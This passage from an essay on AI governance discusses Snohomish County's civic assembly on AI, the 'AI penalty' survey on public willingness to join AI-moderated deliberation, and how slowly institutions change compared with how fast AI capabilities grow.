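The assembly passed 35 recommendations, each of which needed 80% support. Members wanted people to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents when they were dealing with AI. They also proposed a permanent oversight board to sort AI systems by risk and plan their audits. The board might be more useful than any single rule, because it could respond to systems that did not exist when the assembly met.

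One proposal said the county should use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments or types of job. It failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, it received 23 votes and needed 24. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the membership at 40, but no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%, so probably fewer than 40 people voted on it.

The assembly presented its report in July 2026, more than ten months after the journalists' story. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council formally recognised the work. Councillors told KNKX that they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but until they do, the county has no new duties.

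The same council acted more decisively on data centres. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, reports that in June it approved an emergency pause on their development, lasting at least six months, while it works out permanent policies. Washington law makes this easier by letting a county impose such a pause first and hold the public hearing within 60 days. Some assembly members had wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators considered much of that outside the assembly's scope.

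The data-centre pause is a small-scale example of putting institutions first. The pause was possible because the county already controlled what people could build on its land. The county has no comparable power over how companies train AI models elsewhere.

Washington's state government has moved more slowly than the county. Its AI task force spent two years on three reports and made eleven policy recommendations, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Legislators introduced bills on eight of them in the 2025–2026 session, but most bills in American legislatures never become law.

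### Why sound recommendations go nowhere

The quality of a public deliberation often has little bearing on whether it influences policy. *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) looks back on more than three decades of citizens' assemblies and similar projects. Officials often ignored thoughtful recommendations from excellent projects, while more modest projects sometimes changed policy.

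Projects have tended to see more follow-through when officials commit themselves before they know what citizens will say, for example by promising to put the recommendations to a vote or to reply publicly by a certain date. Some projects without such promises have still shifted a debate. Officials made a promise of this kind in Taiwan's Uber consultation. Snohomish councillors supported the assembly from the start, but supporting an assembly is easier than agreeing to vote on whatever it proposes.

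The number of participants also matters, because elected officials answer to the whole electorate and 29 well-informed people are too few to vote them out. Leighninger thinks many more residents need to follow the process, answer surveys or attend meetings for a recommendation to have enough political force. AI could help by letting thousands of people contribute, as Polis already does.

Timing is a harder problem for supporters of faster deliberation. Leighninger points out that citizens can usually reach a conclusion after a few months of organising and a few days of discussion. The government may then take months or years to decide, and by then public interest has faded. AI-mediated deliberation therefore speeds up a stage that is often fast already. A tool that reminded the public what officials had promised and showed whether they had done it might have more effect than one that shortened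 a citizens' assembly from three weekends to one.

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* also says that no digital technology, including AI, can repair the weak connection between public participation and government decisions. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than in 2021. People who expect officials to ignore them have little reason to take part, however good the software is.

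Leighninger's main remedy is to make deliberation a regular part of government. Before some statewide votes in Oregon, for example, a small group of citizens studies the proposal and publishes its findings for all voters. Research found that voters who merely knew about the group's work felt differently about their own ability to influence politics. Such a process doesn't need to win officials' attention each time, but creating it requires the slow institutional change that Karnofsky doubts will come soon enough.

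### The AI penalty

Citizens may also be reluctant to adopt the tools. Participants in DeepMind's trials preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, but they had already agreed to take part in an experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested whether the prospect of AI would make people less willing to take part in deliberation.

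In February 2025, researchers surveyed 1,850 adults representative of the German population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, chosen at random from twelve involved in running an online discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising arguments, checking facts and translating. In three of the six, also chosen at random, AI would do the task, and in the other three people would. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in joining such a discussion and how good they expected it to be.

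When AI did the task, interest fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale and expected quality fell by 0.29. The share of answers showing willingness to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share expecting good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". The average effects are modest, about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality, but an organiser who announced the use of AI might lose about one volunteer in six.

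People objected to AI particularly when it summarised contributions, organised arguments or combined opinions, the jobs researchers most want to give it. They were about as comfortable with an AI fact-checker as with a human one. Of the 761 respondents who showed almost no interest in at least one AI-run discussion, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

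An organiser can replace lost volunteers by sending more invitations, but it is harder to correct for who drops out. The loss of interest grew by 0.13 points for each extra point of concern about AI's risks. Someone one standard deviation more worried than average would lose about 0.47 points of interest, compared with 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried than average.

Suppose half the public is worried about AI, and using an AI moderator cuts the share willing to join from 47% to 36% among worried people and to 44% among everyone else. Worried people would then make up 45% of the volunteers instead of 50%. Balancing the group by age, gender and education might not correct this. In an assembly about AI regulation, the imbalance would tilt the result towards people who already trust the technology. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI on the sign-up form and balance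 the group on those too, or offer some discussions without AI.

The survey asked about imaginary discussions, and people often act differently when invited to a real one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also note that the penalty might differ in other countries, and that it could shrink as AI becomes ordinary or grow if people lose their jobs to it. Among respondents who used AI more often, the penalty was slightly smaller for willingness to join but not for expected quality. More experience with AI may therefore make some people more willing to join without convincing them that they will be treated fairly.

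### Why weak institutions struggle to adopt tools

Supporters of the tools-first view offer tools as a way to make weak institutions more competent, but an institution needs some competence to use them well. Its staff have to choose a suitable product, notice its errors and act on its correct output. Supporters of a pause face a similar difficulty, since weak institutions would have to coordinate a great deal to carry it out.

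According to the OECD, a lack of skills is a major barrier to government use of AI and helps explain its limited success. Skills gaps are largest in local government, where most of the 50 uses took place. An agency that lacks technical staff tends to buy from an outside company. This can cost more and leave the agency dependent on that company, while its own staff still do not learn enough to question the product.

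The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an extreme case. The tax authority used a flawed algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay large sums. But the software was only part of the failure. Under the rules at the time, a family could lose its entire benefit over a small paperwork mistake. Officials dismissed complaints, and for years the courts upheld the officials' strict interpretation of the law. A better institution would have noticed early that many of the accusations were false. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

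The same AI tool can help one agency and harm another. As a hypothetical example, suppose the tool makes the wrong recommendation in 10% of cases, and two agencies follow it except when they catch a mistake. A well-run agency that used to get 4% of its cases wrong catches four-fifths of the AI's mistakes, so its error rate falls to 2%. A badly run agency that used to get 8% wrong catches only a tenth of them, so its error rate rises to 9%.

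Better AI weakens this objection. If the tool is wrong in only 4% of cases, the badly run agency's error rate falls to 3.6%, less than half its previous rate, even though its staff are no better at checking. More reliable models therefore reduce the competence needed for routine decisions. They help much less when an agency knows the right answer but does not want to act on it, or when its purpose is bad.

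Supporters of the tools could start with agencies that are already fairly competent and let others copy what works. Many reforms spread this way, and it would avoid some disasters. But it would also widen the gap between strong and weak institutions at first, and the risk of a catastrophe may depend mostly on the weakest ones.

### Institutional time and AI time

If the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over *m* months. The table shows how much it would grow in the time that various institutional changes took or might take.

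| Institutional change | Time | Growth in AI task length at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| New US rule for allocating lungs | About a week | Almost none |
| Taiwan's deliberation on AI to its anti-fraud law | 4 months | 2 times |
| Minimum length of Snohomish County's data-centre pause | 6 months | 3 times |
| News reports to the Snohomish assembly's recommendations | 10 months | 7 times |
| UK AI taskforce to its first published test results | 13 months | 12 times |
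| Washington State's AI task force | 2 years | 100 times |
| LessWrong estimate for changing large institutions | 3 years | 1,000 times |

The last figure would take AI from doing a week of human work to doing about twenty years of it. The trend could slow down or speed up long before then, so this is not a forecast. The calculation is meaningless over a period as long as the twenty years of kidney reform.

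The figures are still useful for judging which changes might arrive in time. The researchers Watney cites see a realistic chance of self-improving AI within 12 to 24 months. A new testing body or an emergency rule could be ready within two years if officials started now. Changing how a large institution makes decisions would probably take longer, if the LessWrong estimate is roughly right.

Slow reforms still have some value because far more capable AI might not arrive soon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it arrives within two years, a 30% chance that it arrives in the four years after that, and a 20% chance that it comes later. If the chance is spread evenly within each period, a one-year reform has a 75% chance of being ready before the AI arrives, and a five-year reform has a 27.5% chance. At the same cost, the five-year reform would have to do about 2.7 times as much good to be the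 better choice.

Some five-year reforms might meet that standard. For example, a trusted international inspectorate could easily be worth more than three times as much as a national reporting rule. But Karnofsky's second objection counts against the slower reform too, because its designers would have to guess what AI and the institutions using it will be like in five years.
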